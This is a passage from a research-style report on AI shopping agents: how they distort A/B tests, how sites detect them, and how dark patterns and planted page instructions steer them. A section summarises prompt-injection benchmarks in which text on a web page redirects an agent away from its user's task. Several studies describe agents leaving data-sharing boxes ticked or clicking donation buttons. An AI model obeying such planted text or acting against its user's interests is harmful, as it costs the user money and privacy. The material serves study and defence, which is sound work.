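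Instacart and the investigators disagree about how the company set each customer's price. Instacart told them that it assigned customers at random, by product category and location. The investigators point to patents, held by Instacart and by a pricing company it bought in 2022, that mention purchase history, age and income. But patents only show what a company might do. Random assignment would also have produced the price differences in the screenshots, so the screenshots are consistent with Instacart's account but don't rule out pricing based on customer data.

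Instacart has since ended all item price tests on its platform and says they never relied on personal data or individual shopping behaviour. Consumer Reports' *Instacart Stops Pricing Tests on Its Platform Amid Outrage From Customers* notes that tests of promotions and discounts continue. In October 2026 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered nine companies, including Instacart, to explain how they set prices. James (2026), in *Full list of companies FTC probing over "personalized pricing"*, stresses that this is a market study, not a finding that anyone broke the law.

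The volunteers were people, but an agent shopping through their accounts would presumably have seen the same prices. An agent can't tell a test price from a standard one in a single session. Discounts are even less reliable. Saltine crackers cost everyone $3.99, but the "original" price was listed as $5.93, $5.99 or $6.69, so an agent looking for bargains would have calculated a discount of 33% for some users and 40% for others. A company that runs agents for many users could detect such tests by comparing the prices its agents find. The investigators needed several hundred volunteers to make that comparison.

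### When agents count as people

In a hypothetical example, a shop tests two checkout layouts, A and B. Agents often get stuck in A's pop-up calendar but do well on B, while people slightly prefer A.

| | Share of visitors | Buy on A | Buy on B |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 80% | 5.0% | 4.8% |
| Agents | 20% | 2.0% | 6.0% |
| All visitors | 100% | 4.40% | 5.04% |

A shop that looks only at the bottom row launches B, although four-fifths of its visitors buy more on A. Agents can decide the result because they react so much more strongly to the layout. Their conversion rate changes by 4 points between the layouts and that of people by only 0.2. If agents make up a share s of visitors, B's lead in percentage points is

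4s − 0.2(1 − s) = 4.2s − 0.2

which is positive once s exceeds about 4.8%.

B does bring in more orders from this mix of visitors, so launching it isn't simply a mistake. But the shop may mistake the result for a fact about people and apply it to its other pages. The result may also not last. If the agents' developers fix the calendar problem, so that agents buy on 6% of visits to either layout, A would sell to 5.2% of all visitors and B still to 5.04%. A bandit algorithm would have sent most people to B long before the fix.

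Agents are more likely to distort tests that count actions short of a sale. According to Digiday's *Marketers face dilemma around rising bot and AI web traffic*, agents add items to carts and sign up for newsletters, which gets them past filters designed for bots that open a page and leave. Clients of one advertising agency paid to show follow-up ads to bots as a result.

It is hard to say how many real sites have enough agents to change a test's result, because most figures come from companies that sell protection against bots, and they count different things. *Turns out Dead Internet Theory was right* (Osmonbekov, 2026) collects several of these figures. Cloudflare attributes 57.5% of webpage requests in June 2026 to bots, and Thales puts bot traffic at 53%, but both figures include many kinds of automated visitor that never shop. HUMAN Security reports that traffic from agents that click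 links and fill in forms grew by 7,851% in a year, but a growth rate doesn't show what share of traffic comes from these agents. In the same data, crawlers that collect training material still make up 67.5% of AI traffic.

A retailer's own count is more useful. Digiday, citing Reuters, reports that "agentic searches" rose from 0.3% to 2.5% of visits to the British retailer John Lewis in a year, though the term may include people who arrive through an AI assistant and then shop for themselves. If agents made up 2.5% of visitors, A would still win the invented checkout test, but by about 0.1 points instead of 0.2. If Manic's estimate for Black Friday is right, agents' share of completed orders is far smaller.

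Researchers who recruit people for online studies also worry that some of their participants are machines. Rilla, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research*, warn that some participants use a language model to help with their answers and others hand the whole study to an agent. People may also behave differently because they suspect that machines are taking part. In the team's pilot study, 45% of participants copied or pasted text on a page with an open question. After the team blocked pasting and added other safeguards, 4.7% tried to copy or paste, and 1.6% used an irrelevant word that appeared on the page only in invisible text.

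Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports that a 2026 study found much less. The study flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 survey companies, and around 16% of 400 responses from Amazon's Mechanical Turk. The flagged answers were poor, whereas chatbots that took the survey as a benchmark outperformed people on nearly all measures, so old-fashioned scripts are a more likely source than modern agents.

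These findings conflict less than they seem to. Copying and pasting is a rough sign of AI use, and a participant who gets help with one answer is still a person taking the survey. The 2026 study also has a weakness, because the survey company Prolific paid for it and supplied the detection tool. The political scientist Sean Westwood, who had shown in 2025 that chatbots can get through online surveys, objected that outsiders can't check the tool. The study also used participants with high approval ratings. Shops don't screen their visitors this way, and many want agents to come and buy, so a shop can't infer much about its own tests from the study.

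### When one version affects the other

In the checkout example, each visitor's chance of buying depended only on the layout that visitor saw. A/B tests rely on this assumption, which statisticians call the stable unit treatment value assumption, or SUTVA. Brennan, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms*, split it into two requirements. There must be no interference, meaning that one visitor's version doesn't affect another visitor's outcome, and no hidden treatments, meaning that a version is the same for everyone who gets it. If both hold, the difference in sales between the two halves of a test is a fair estimate of how sales would differ if everyone got B instead of A.

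Limited stock causes interference. Suppose the shop has 100 pairs of headphones and layout B lets visitors pay faster. During the test, visitors who see B buy 60 pairs and those who see A buy the remaining 40. B appears to increase sales by 50%, but the shop would still sell 100 pairs if everyone saw B.

Ordinary tests of rankers and other recommendation software can be biased because the old and new versions both train on everyone's clicks and purchases. Suppose a new ranker recommends unfamiliar headphones and some of them sell well. The old ranker also trains on those sales and starts recommending the same headphones. The test then compares the new ranker with a better version of the old one than would exist if the old one ran alone. Brennan and colleagues call the resulting error *symbiosis bias*. They compare the ordinary test with three alternatives, each of which reduced the bias in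 simulations but had drawbacks.

| Design | How it works | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test | Both rankers train on all the data | Each ranker learns from the other's visitors |
| Data-diverted | Each ranker trains only on its own visitors' data | Less data makes both rankers worse, perhaps unequally |
| Cluster-randomised | Groups of similar visitors get the same ranker | Data still leak between groups that overlap |
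| User-corpus co-diverted | The test divides both visitors and products between the rankers | Each ranker has fewer products to recommend |

They also looked for the bias in a real test on a large recommendation system, in which whole countries got either the old algorithm or one that promoted recently published content. Among the countries that kept the old algorithm, those that had shared more content with the treated countries before the test engaged more with the promoted content during it. Leaking data would produce this pattern, but the experimenters didn't assign the overlap at random, so trends common to similar countries might explain part of it.

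Li and colleagues study when sharing data makes the worse algorithm win a test. The greedy algorithm, used alone, can get stuck on a bad product because it never tries the others again. When it shares data with ε-greedy in a test, it also learns from ε-greedy's random trials. It can then always show the best product without trying bad ones itself, so it beats ε-greedy. If the shop then launches the greedy algorithm for everyone, the random trials stop and it can get stuck again.

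When the greedy algorithm runs on its own, its regret (its shortfall against always showing the best product) grows in proportion to the number of rounds T, but with shared data it stays below a constant. The measured difference between the two algorithms then grows only like log T and has the wrong sign, so the test favors the greedy algorithm. The test still picks the right winner if an algorithm is worse because it experiments too much.

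Companies often increase a new version's traffic in stages, and Li and colleagues suggest checking overall results at each stage. If those results get worse as the apparent winner gets more traffic, it is probably the wrong choice.

A test can also mislead because it is too small for the rest of the system to react. Zheng and Zhao (2025), in *Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments*, both of the games platform Roblox, start from an idea familiar from performative prediction. They write D(π) for the users, items and behaviour that result once everyone gets version π. If Y is the outcome of interest, π₀ the old version and π₁ the new one, the true effect of a launch is

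τ* = E[Y(π₁)] under D(π₁) − E[Y(π₀)] under D(π₀)

A test that gives π₁ to a share ρ of visitors measures a different quantity, τ_exp(ρ), in a world that still mostly runs on π₀. The *algorithm adaptation bias* is the gap between them:

Bias(ρ) = τ_exp(ρ) − τ*

Suppose a new product page would raise sales by 3% once sellers had retaken their photos to suit it. During the test, only 5% of visitors see the page, so no seller retakes any photos, and the measured gain is 1%. The estimate has a bias of −2 percentage points, which favours the old page.

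At Roblox, tests of a new thumbnail format found no significant effect, but results were consistently better after each of two launches. Changes to ranking formulas showed small gains in tests and larger ones after launch. Zheng and Zhao suggest that creators adjusted their thumbnails and that popular items gained further exposure. Comparisons before and after a launch can also reflect other changes, so this evidence is only suggestive. Zheng and Zhao recommend including a phase with a 50/50 split and checking whether the effect grows as the new version's share increases.

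Agents could strengthen this advantage of the old version. An agent whose developer tuned it on the old checkout would fail more often on a new one, and those failures would count against the new design in a two-week test. The developer's next update might remove them, but by then the shop may have dropped the design.

### How sites recognise agents

An agent's operator can let websites identify it by publishing the network addresses it uses, or by signing its requests with a secret key, which is how Web Bot Auth works. A signature is hard to forge, but signing is voluntary. Many agents run in ordinary browsers on their users' own computers, so their network address and browser name look like any other visitor's.

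Sites can also look for characteristic traces, or *fingerprints*. In *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) built a test site where visitors book a flight, shop and post in a forum. They sent seven agents through it 1,000 times each, among them OpenAI's Atlas browser, Anthropic's Claude for Chrome and Perplexity's Comet, and had 56 students do the same tasks. Behaviour distinguished the agents much better than browser details such as screen size and time zone, which several agents shared. Some agents paste whole answers where people type, some delete text and retype it, and some jump to a button without moving the mouse across the page. A classifier that used such features detected all seven agents, while Cloudflare's commercial bot detection detected one.

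Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Agent Are You?*, added clues from the network connection, such as how a visitor's software sets up encryption and what it puts in its request headers. Their classifier told six agents, people and traditional crawlers apart with 100% accuracy, but early in a visit, after three requests, its F1 score, which combines missed and false identifications, was just over 60%. A shop that assigns a layout on the first page would have to identify the visitor from very little data.

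Both teams worked on their own test sites with a few agents and small groups of people. Agents may also come to imitate human typing and mouse movement. If agents are a small share of visitors, they are hard to detect without wrongly flagging people. Osmonbekov cites a University of Bamberg study in which detection systems partly blocked 7% to 15% of real traffic by mistake. At the lower rate, if agents were 2.5% of visitors, a system that caught every agent would flag 25 agents and about 68 people out of every 1,000 visitors.

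### What sites do once they recognise an agent

Websites and advertisers already respond to automated visitors in ways other than blocks like Amazon's. Kang and colleagues cite research in which sites gave detected bots misleading content or CAPTCHAs, the puzzles meant to stop software. According to them, only 2% of the 10,000 most popular sites use active blocking. Advertisers have narrowed the group of visitors they pay to reach a second time. The co-founder of the pillow brand Mellow Sleep told Digiday that the company would rather classify automated visitors than block them, because traffic sent by AI assistants converts at several times its average rate.

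A shop that can classify visitors could also fix the checkout test by excluding agents or reporting their results separately. It could then show layout A to people and layout B to agents and sell to 5.2% of all visitors, more than with either layout alone. The same classifier would let the shop show agents different products or charge them more, though charging agents more is not a documented practice. Instacart's tests show that a platform can charge shoppers different prices at the same moment, but not that anyone has set a price because the buyer was an agent.

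An agent that identifies itself therefore accepts whatever treatment a shop gives to agents. If the shop offers agents a direct checkout, the operator has a good reason to sign every request. If the shop blocks agents, the operator is better off when the agent passes for a person, and the shop has to resort to fingerprinting or legal action.

Amazon sued Perplexity, whose Comet browser includes an assistant that can shop in a user's Amazon account. In March 2026 Amazon won a preliminary injunction blocking the assistant. The Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals overturned it on August 4 and returned the case to the district court. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, explains that the ruling depended on who "accesses" Amazon's computers under federal hacking law. Comet runs on the user's machine and loads pages like any other browser. The assistant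 sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions from them, but those servers never contact Amazon's directly. The judges concluded that the user accesses the site and that the assistant is a tool. Amazon's claim under a similar California law failed for the same reason.

Amazon asked the full court to reconsider, according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that on September 10 the court rejected Amazon's latest request and left the August ruling in place. The ruling concerns an injunction, so the case continues. Its reasoning relies on the assistant working through the user's own browser, and an agent that visits Amazon from its operator's servers might fare differently. Amazon can also still set rules in its terms of service, and the ruling,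 as Rijo describes it, does not oblige the company to make its pages work for agents.

### Tests on simulated visitors

Because live tests are slow and use up visitors, some companies now test changes on AI agents that simulate customers. Lu and colleagues tested a shorter list of search filters on Amazon's live site with 1,000 agents, half on each design, while Amazon ran the same test on 2 million people. The agents took about 6 actions and searched 1.4 times per session, while people took 16 actions and searched 6.4 times.

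The paper reports that agents made 414 purchases with the shorter list and 403 with the longer one, with 500 agents in each group. It reports the difference as significant, with a chi-squared statistic of 5.51, but a standard test on those counts gives about 0.8, far below the 3.84 needed for significance. The human test pointed the same way, but a single test would agree in direction half the time by chance.

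*SimGym* (Castelo, Zanjani Foumani and colleagues, 2026) offers better evidence. The system, built at the e-commerce company Shopify, uses a shop's traffic records to give each agent a shopping goal and a persona, such as a price-conscious buyer who compares many products. Across 20 shops that had changed their design, the agents' add-to-cart rate moved in the same direction as people's 69% of the time, and the correlation between the sizes of the changes was 0.64. Agreement in direction fell to 55% when the agents had no memory of earlier steps, and to 52% when they had a goal but no persona.

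The study's evidence is limited because its human results come from comparing shops before and after each redesign, not from randomised tests, although the researchers excluded shops with promotions, price changes and other obvious disturbances. The sample is also small enough that coin tosses would match the results at 14 or more of 20 shops about 6% of the time.

The largest of these checks, *Can AI Agents Simulate A/B Test Outcomes?* (Hut and Masoero, 2026), is also the least encouraging. Hut and Masoero, both at Amazon, simulated 67 past marketing tests with 1,000 agents each, pairing every agent with a real customer from the original test. The simulations got the direction of the effect right 70% of the time, compared with 57% for always predicting an improvement. The effects were so small compared with the noise that even a repeat of the same human test would agree with the original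 only 69% of the time. Because the simulated customers tended to predict improvements anyway, Hut and Masoero conclude that the 70% is not clear evidence of predictive ability. When they sorted the results into launch, harmful and inconclusive, the simulation matched the human test 41% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing.

The simulated customers also overreacted, showing much larger effects than the real tests did. Hut and Masoero corrected for this by having the agents predict how customers had behaved before each test, which was already known, and using the errors to adjust the forecasts for the test itself. This cut the squared error about 77-fold across 16 tests. But when most true effects are small, any forecast that shrinks toward zero will have a small error, so the smaller error doesn't mean that the simulation got better at picking winners.

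If real shopping agents overreact in the same way, a modest share of them could change the result of a live test, as in the checkout example. Agents that simulate a customer may behave differently from agents that buy for one, so only measuring the latter separately on live traffic would show whether they overreact too. Castelo and colleagues propose using SimGym in an automatic process that repeatedly suggests design changes, tests them on simulated buyers and passes the most promising ones to merchants. Pages chosen this way would suit people only as far as people respond like the simulated buyers.

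## Interfaces designed to steer the visitor

A process that keeps whatever raises sales will also keep designs that raise sales by misleading people. The designer Harry Brignull named such designs *dark patterns* in 2010. *Dark Patterns* (Narayanan, Mathur and colleagues, 2020) describes them as interfaces that benefit an online service by leading users into decisions they might not otherwise make. For example, to get people on low incomes to use its paid programme, the tax software TurboTax hid the free filing programme that the US government required for them. Facebook asked users for phone numbers to secure their accounts and then used the numbers to target ads.

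Estimates of how often dark patterns appear vary widely. *Mobilizing Research and Regulatory Action on Dark Patterns and Deceptive Design Practices* quotes a 2022 report for the European Commission that found at least one dark pattern on 97% of the most popular websites and apps in the EU. Zhang, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Click That*, cite a 2019 study that found them on 11% of shopping sites. The surveys covered different sites and probably counted different things. Even at 11%, an agent that shops on many sites will encounter dark patterns regularly.

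### How tests select dark patterns

*Dark Patterns* traces these designs to three trends. Retail has a long history of deceptive and manipulative practices. Research and public policy contributed nudging, which influences what people choose by making small changes to how the choice is presented. The design community contributed growth hacking, in which a company runs constant experiments to gain users and sales.

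Such experiments can produce a dark pattern even if nobody intends to deceive anyone. Suppose the headphone shop sells a $15 warranty at checkout and tests whether to tick the box in advance. Out of every 1,000 buyers, 40 take the warranty when the box starts empty and 150 when it starts ticked, which adds $1,650 in revenue. The test doesn't distinguish buyers who wanted the warranty from buyers who overlooked the box, and most complaints arrive after the test has ended. The shop judges the result by sales alone, so it adopts the ticked box, and next month's test starts from there.

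Agents can strengthen this selection even if the shop doesn't recognise them as agents. If they leave the box ticked more often than people do, their orders make the ticked version look even better.

Language models now write some of the designs that enter such tests. In *Deception at Scale*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026) had four models from 2024 and 2025 produce 1,080 parts of shop pages, such as carts, deal banners and cancellation forms. When the instructions stated no priority, 52.5% of the parts contained at least one deceptive design. The share rose to 68.3% when the instructions listed business goals, such as maximising sales and conversion, though the goals didn't mention deception. When the instructions were to make the page clear and easy to use, the share was 46.7%, which was not a statistically significant difference from the baseline.

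The study's definition of deception is broad. The most frequent tactic was colour that encourages a click, such as a red button that would create urgency, according to a model's output. Many people would call that ordinary advertising. Other designs were plainly worse, including a cart from which customers could not remove items and a cancellation form that only let members pause their membership. The increase in deception under business goals is more informative than the overall level of deception, because the annotators used the same criteria throughout.

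Chen and colleagues then tried prompting two of the models to produce fewer deceptive designs. A prompt that listed human values, such as privacy, autonomy and informed consent, gave the lowest share of deceptive designs, 38.9% compared with 54.2% at baseline. With only 72 parts per condition, the differences between prompts could be due to chance. The study didn't measure whether deceptive designs sell more, so it shows which designs models would supply for a test, but not which would be kept afterward.

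### Six kinds of dark pattern

*DECEPTICON* (Cuvin, Zhu and Yang, 2025) is the largest test of how agents handle dark patterns. It covers six categories, and the table gives an example of each and the share of tasks in which that category worked, with the range across six agents.

| Category | How it works | Example | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sneaking | Adds costs or products without clear consent | Premium shipping is already ticked | 50–86% | 55% |
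| Urgency | Creates artificial time pressure | A countdown timer for an offer | 50–88% | 23% |
| Misdirection | Draws attention to one option and obscures others | A double negative in a question about data sharing | 47–66% | 23% |
| Social proof | Points to what other people supposedly do | An invented count of people viewing the item | 60–94% | 18% |
| Obstruction | Makes an unwelcome action needlessly hard | Easy sign-up, difficult cancellation | 86–100% | 44% |
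| Forced action | Presents an extra step as a requirement | A demand to create an account before buying | 46–72% | 34% |

DECEPTICON has 600 tasks on generated websites and 100 on saved copies of real ones. Each task pairs a goal, such as buying a bouquet for under $30, with one dark pattern that the visitor can avoid. Cuvin and colleagues recorded whether the agent reached the goal and, separately, whether the pattern worked. An agent that buys the right bouquet but also an unwanted vase reaches the goal and still falls for the pattern.

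The generated tasks have control versions without the dark pattern. On these, every agent completed at least 98% of tasks and none ended up with the unwanted result, so the patterns caused the failures on the versions that had them. For a human baseline, 200 people recruited online did a sample of the tasks without knowing what the study was about.

On the generated tasks, the agents fell for the pattern 60% to 79% of the time and people 31%. OpenAI's o3 with the agent software Browser Use did best, and GPT-4o with a simpler set-up did worst. Agents also fell for it more often than people on the real pages (55% to 71% versus 33%), so the gap isn't just a product of artificial websites.

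Cuvin and colleagues designed a loop for making the generated patterns. A language model adds a dark pattern to a page, an agent attempts the task, and the model uses the result to make the next version harder. People checked the resulting candidates and discarded almost 70% of them. The researchers ran the loop only once to avoid tailoring the patterns to the agent's habits, so DECEPTICON measures how agents handle patterns made for people. A shop that tests new versions every week on traffic that includes agents would run a similar loop many times. Its patterns might work better on agents than these did, although the agents' developers could also respond between rounds.

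### Whether agents do worse than people

Results were less uniform in three other studies. In *Investigating the Impact of Dark Patterns on LLM-Based Web Agents*, Ersoy, Lee and colleagues (2026) built TrickyArena, a set of four websites with 14 dark patterns that the researchers can switch on and off. Six agents, all running on GPT-4o, attempted 88 combinations of a task and a single pattern, three times each. They fell for the pattern 41% of the time on average.

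*SusBench* (Guo, Wolfe and colleagues, 2026) used a browser extension to insert dark patterns into 55 live websites, including Amazon and Starbucks. Five agents and 29 people did shopping tasks on these sites, and 25 of the 29 people thought the patterns came from the websites themselves. People avoided 67.5% of the patterns and the agents avoided between 62% and 68%, with no statistically detectable difference.

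*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested six agents on 16 dark patterns, with one task per pattern. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, all running in Browser Use, each fell for six. OpenAI's Operator avoided 11 and stopped to ask the user about the other five, so it fell for none. In a second experiment, 22 people fell for the same patterns about 28% of the time.

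| Test | Setting | Agents fell for it | People fell for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| DECEPTICON | 600 tasks on generated sites | 60–79% | 31% |
| DECEPTICON | 100 tasks on saved real sites | 55–71% | 33% |
| TrickyArena | 88 scenarios on four built sites | 12–72% | No comparison |
| SusBench | 313 tasks on 55 live sites | 32–38% | 33% |
| Tang and colleagues | 16 tasks on built sites | From none to 6 of 16 in the agents above | 28% |

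The rates for people are very close, so the disagreement is about agents. It is clearest for social proof, which worked on agents in 60% to 94% of DECEPTICON's tasks but only 6% to 7% of SusBench's. In the study of 16 patterns, all six agents avoided it.

A likely reason is that the patterns relate to the task differently. In SusBench's example, the claim about other users promotes a free trial that the user never asked for, so the agent can simply decline it. DECEPTICON embeds its patterns in the task itself. An agent told to buy the best air fryer has to decide what "best" means, and a claim about popularity looks like evidence. If this explanation is right, agents are good at ignoring offers unrelated to their goal but poor at doubting information that seems to help with it. Nobody has yet tested this by putting the same claim in both an unrelated offer and the task itself.

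SusBench's human participants had a median age of 25 and shopped online at least weekly, and Guo and colleagues cite research in which older and less educated consumers were more susceptible. An agent that does no better than a young, experienced shopper could still protect someone who falls for these designs more often. SusBench is also too small to rule out moderate differences between people and agents on particular patterns. People unticked preselected options 44% of the time and the agents 13% to 37%, but none of these differences was statistically significant in the study's test.

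### Whether more capable agents are easier to steer

Cuvin and colleagues conclude that more capable models are more susceptible to the patterns. In their detailed results, the smallest of four Qwen2.5-VL models, with 3 billion parameters, fell for 44% of the patterns, and the largest, with 72 billion, fell for 74%. When they raised the limit on Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning from 256 tokens, or pieces of text, to 16,384, the share it fell for rose from about 38% to 71%. The third model, o3, fell for 67% to 70% whatever its reasoning effort.

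But an agent that gets stuck early never encounters the pattern. The smallest Qwen model achieved the user's goal in only 12% of tasks, so in at least 44% it neither achieved the goal nor fell for the pattern. Excluding tasks with neither outcome, the pattern worked in at least 79% of the smallest model's tasks and at least 74% of the largest model's. Gemini's figures become about 70% with little reasoning and 73% with a lot. These are all lower bounds, because a run can both achieve the goal and fall for the pattern. They suggest that much of the apparent rise comes from agents getting far enough to encounter the pattern.

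TrickyArena gives stronger evidence that better agents can be worse at resisting. Browser Use and Skyvern, which completed more than 70% of tasks on clean pages, fell for 69% and 72% of the patterns, while Agent-E, a weaker agent, fell for 12%. Ersoy and colleagues watched recordings of runs in which the weaker agents avoided the pattern but failed the task, and found that in most of them the agent had stalled or stopped too early. This doesn't explain the whole gap, because even among the tasks that each agent completed with a pattern present, Browser Use fell for it in 77% and Agent-E in 28%. However, Agent-E may have completed mainly the easier tasks.

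All of these agents used GPT-4o, so the difference came from the software around the model. When Ersoy and colleagues changed the model in three of them, the agents fell for 66% of patterns with Gemini 2.5 Pro, 54% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 51% with GPT-4o. The three models completed almost the same share of tasks on pages without the patterns.

The trend may reverse among stronger models. In the same simple set-up, GPT-5 fell for the manipulation in 71% of DECEPTICON's generated tasks, compared with 79% for the older GPT-4o. GPT-5 also had the best score of SusBench's agents, by a small margin. The evidence supports the claim that agents become more susceptible as they go from incompetent to competent, but it doesn't show that susceptibility keeps rising as they improve further. All four studies used models from 2024 and 2025, so their percentages may not apply to the agents that people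 shop with now.

### Why agents fall for them

Developers usually train and grade web agents on whether they finish the task, so the training does little to encourage extra steps that protect the user. In the study by Tang and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3 both noted that a box for sharing personal information was already ticked, and left it ticked. Claude also noticed a duplicate item in the cart and checked out anyway. Of the people who shopped for themselves, 70% noticed the extra item and corrected the order.

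The habit of clearing obstacles quickly also makes agents easier to steer. Browser Use and Skyvern were especially vulnerable to pop-ups and other barriers that appear early in a task, since pressing "accept" is often the fastest way past them. Browser Use ignored an advertisement for political donations when it was the only dark pattern on a news site, but when three pop-ups were added, it clicked "donate now", apparently while trying to open the article.

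Agents also trust what they read on the page. In one DECEPTICON task, two air fryers both cost $882.90, but the page listed one as reduced from $1,669.99. The agent took the discount as a sign of higher quality and chose that one. More reasoning can make this worse. When allowed only a little reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Flash closed a pop-up for an air fryer and dismissed it as marketing. When allowed much more, it also closed the pop-up, but later recalled it as a possible sign that the air fryer was worthwhile, and bought it.

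Some agents recognise a trick and then reason badly about it. One identified a question about data sharing as a deceptive double negative, correctly worked out what it meant, and still chose the answer that allowed the sharing.

How an agent reads a page also affects which manipulative designs it avoids. In SusBench, agents that worked from screenshots alone avoided 66% of pop-up ads, while Browser Use avoided 93% to 100%, probably because it also reads the page's code and can find a faint close button. The screenshot agents avoided 84% of disguised ads, compared with 45% to 69% for Browser Use. Browser Use draws a box around each button, and the box sometimes left out the small word "Advertisement" above it.

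Most of these explanations come from the text that agents write while working, which may not reflect what drove their choices. Tang and colleagues had to ask Operator for its reasons after the task was over. Failures with visible causes, such as the label outside the box, are easier to verify because a developer can change the box and run the test again.

### Defences

The simplest defence is a warning in the agent's instructions. Cuvin and colleagues gave four models definitions and examples of dark patterns and told the models to avoid them. The average rate at which the models fell for the patterns dropped from 75% to 63%. Ersoy and colleagues tested increasingly detailed warnings in two scenarios. The most effective warning named the particular pattern and explained how to avoid it, but agents still fell for 43% of the patterns.

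A *guardrail model* is a second model that checks the page and warns the agent about what it finds. In DECEPTICON, guardrail warnings reduced the average share of dark patterns that agents fell for to 46%. But this test assumed perfect detection, so the agent always received the warning for the right category. In a separate test, the models found the dark pattern at some point in only 63% to 73% of tasks. If a guardrail caught two-thirds of the patterns and the missed ones worked as often as they did without warnings, agents would fall for about 56% overall.

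The warnings would also cause problems in a real shop. For urgency and social proof, where the guardrail helped most, they included an instruction to pick any other item without the pattern. This rule is safe in a test where the pattern always marks the wrong choice, but in the headphone shop it could make the agent reject the most suitable pair because the page correctly reports that many people bought it.

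Tang and colleagues tested whether having a person watch the agent helps. Each of their 22 participants did eight tasks alone and watched recordings of Operator doing eight others. They could stop a recording if they disagreed with the agent, and letting it continue counted as approval. Averaged over the 16 patterns, the failure rate fell from 28% to 15%. The largest improvement was on harmful default settings, which people avoided 33% of the time alone and 80% when watching the agent.

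The paper counts 14 of 16 patterns as improved, but its figures show improvement on ten, no change on four and worse results on two. One of the two that worsened was forced registration, where avoidance fell from 40% to 25%. With about 11 people per condition, that drop amounts to one or two people.

Oversight also seems to work partly through users' general caution. Participants often stopped the agent without having spotted the dark pattern, because it had done something unexpected, such as skipping the terms and conditions. They reported noticing fewer dark patterns than when they worked alone, and several looked only at the product the agent had chosen. An agent that needs constant watching also saves its user little time. Operator stops only at sensitive steps, which is more practical, but this helps only if the user then decides better than the agent would.

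Zhang and colleagues instead train a separate evaluator to approve or reject each click before the agent makes it. Their system, DUDE, works in two stages. In the first, the evaluator sees a screenshot, the task and a proposed click. It judges whether the click is legitimate, useless or deceptive and gives its confidence γ, a number between 0 and 1. Its reward is

R = γ if the judgement is right

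R = −α · ω · γ if it is wrong

The factor α adjusts the penalty for ambiguous cases, and ω weights each error by its seriousness. Rejecting a legitimate click has ω = 1, while approving a deceptive one has ω = 10. With α = 1, approving a click that is either legitimate or deceptive has a positive expected reward only if the chance of deception is below 1 in 11. Without these weights, the evaluator approved deceptive clicks in 28% of cases instead of 10%.

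In the second stage, another model analyzes the evaluator's remaining mistakes and writes short guidance for the evaluator's prompt. The evaluator needs no further training for this, so developers can keep updating the guidance after release.

On 200 test tasks, an agent based on the UI-TARS model fell for deception in 23.5% of tasks without DUDE and 1.5% with it. Its completion rate rose from 43.5% to 58%. With a smaller evaluator, deception fell to zero but completion dropped to 35.5%, so the result depends on how well the evaluator recognises harmless clicks. Two other agents fell for deception in only 2% and 4% of tasks without DUDE. One of them, GLM-4.6V-Flash, had mostly clicked on nothing useful, and its completion rate rose from 9.5% to 60.5% largely because the evaluator rejected those clicks too.

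When Zhang and colleagues gave only the written guidance to a closed commercial model, the deception rate fell from 25% to 19%. That modest change may better indicate what a company could gain without retraining. The researchers also tested on still screenshots, whereas a live shop can change its page after the agent clicks. An evaluator trained on last year's deceptive designs would face the same gap between training and release as the agent it protects, because sites' own tests would keep favoring designs that get past it.

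### Instructions planted in pages

A dark pattern steers a visitor toward something the site offers, and it usually works on people as well as agents. *Prompt injection* differs in that it targets the software. Someone places text on a page that an agent may mistake for instructions from its user, aiming to replace the user's task with another. The text can come from an outsider who can write on the page, for example in a review or a message, so even an honest shop can expose an agent to it.

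*It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* tests agents on realistic copies of websites that contain planted instructions using persuasion techniques. The instructions diverted six models in 25% of tasks on average, ranging from 13% for GPT-5 to 43% for DeepSeek-R1. Small changes in the instructions' wording or placement could double their success rate.

GPT-5's 13% is far below its 71% in DECEPTICON, although the tasks are too different for a direct comparison. A rule that agents should never take orders from a page would in principle stop planted instructions, but it would not stop a pre-ticked warranty, which involves no order and is added unless the agent unticks it. Ersoy and colleagues note that dark patterns are widespread and well documented, while published real-world cases of prompt injection against web agents remain scarce.

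### Whether the law protects someone with an agent

Several laws already restrict dark patterns. In the United States, Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans unfair or deceptive business practices. Guo and colleagues point to past cases against interfaces that renewed subscriptions without users' knowledge and against "verified" badges with no verification behind them. In the European Union, the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive covers deceptive practices in general. Chen and colleagues summarise the Digital Services Act, fully in effect since February 2024, as banning online interfaces that deceive or unduly nudge users. California's privacy law defines "dark pattern" and does not allow companies to obtain consent through one.

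These rules were written for human users, but they should apply fairly easily to agents when the design would also mislead a person. If the headphone shop hides a $15 warranty in every visitor's cart, it does the same thing whether a person or an agent checks out, and the user loses $15 either way.

A design that mainly fools agents is harder to judge. US and EU authorities generally assess a practice by its likely effect on a reasonable or average consumer. In DECEPTICON, social proof worked on some agents more than 90% of the time but on people only 18%. A shop could argue that an ordinary customer would have seen through such a claim, and that the user chose to rely on software that didn't. The user could reply that the agent is only a tool, which is how the appeals court treated Comet's assistant in Amazon's case against Perplexity. But that ruling concerned access to computers, and a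 court might reason differently about consumer protection.

Responsibility is also unclear when the site's design, the agent's mistake and the user's approval all contributed to a purchase. Tang and colleagues call for rules that extend consumer protection to people who act through agents and specify who is accountable. Users could also have trouble proving what happened, because they may never have seen the page and the shop may have been showing several versions of it. An agent that saves a screenshot of each step would give its user some evidence.

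Regulators could send agents through websites to find manipulative designs, as Guo and colleagues suggest, since agents and people in their study struggled with the same kinds of pattern. The results suggest looking first for hidden information, preselected options and confusing wording, which agents and people together avoided only 11%, 29% and 45% of the time, respectively. Shaming messages and prominent buttons rarely worked on either group.

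## Rankings, recommendations and product listings

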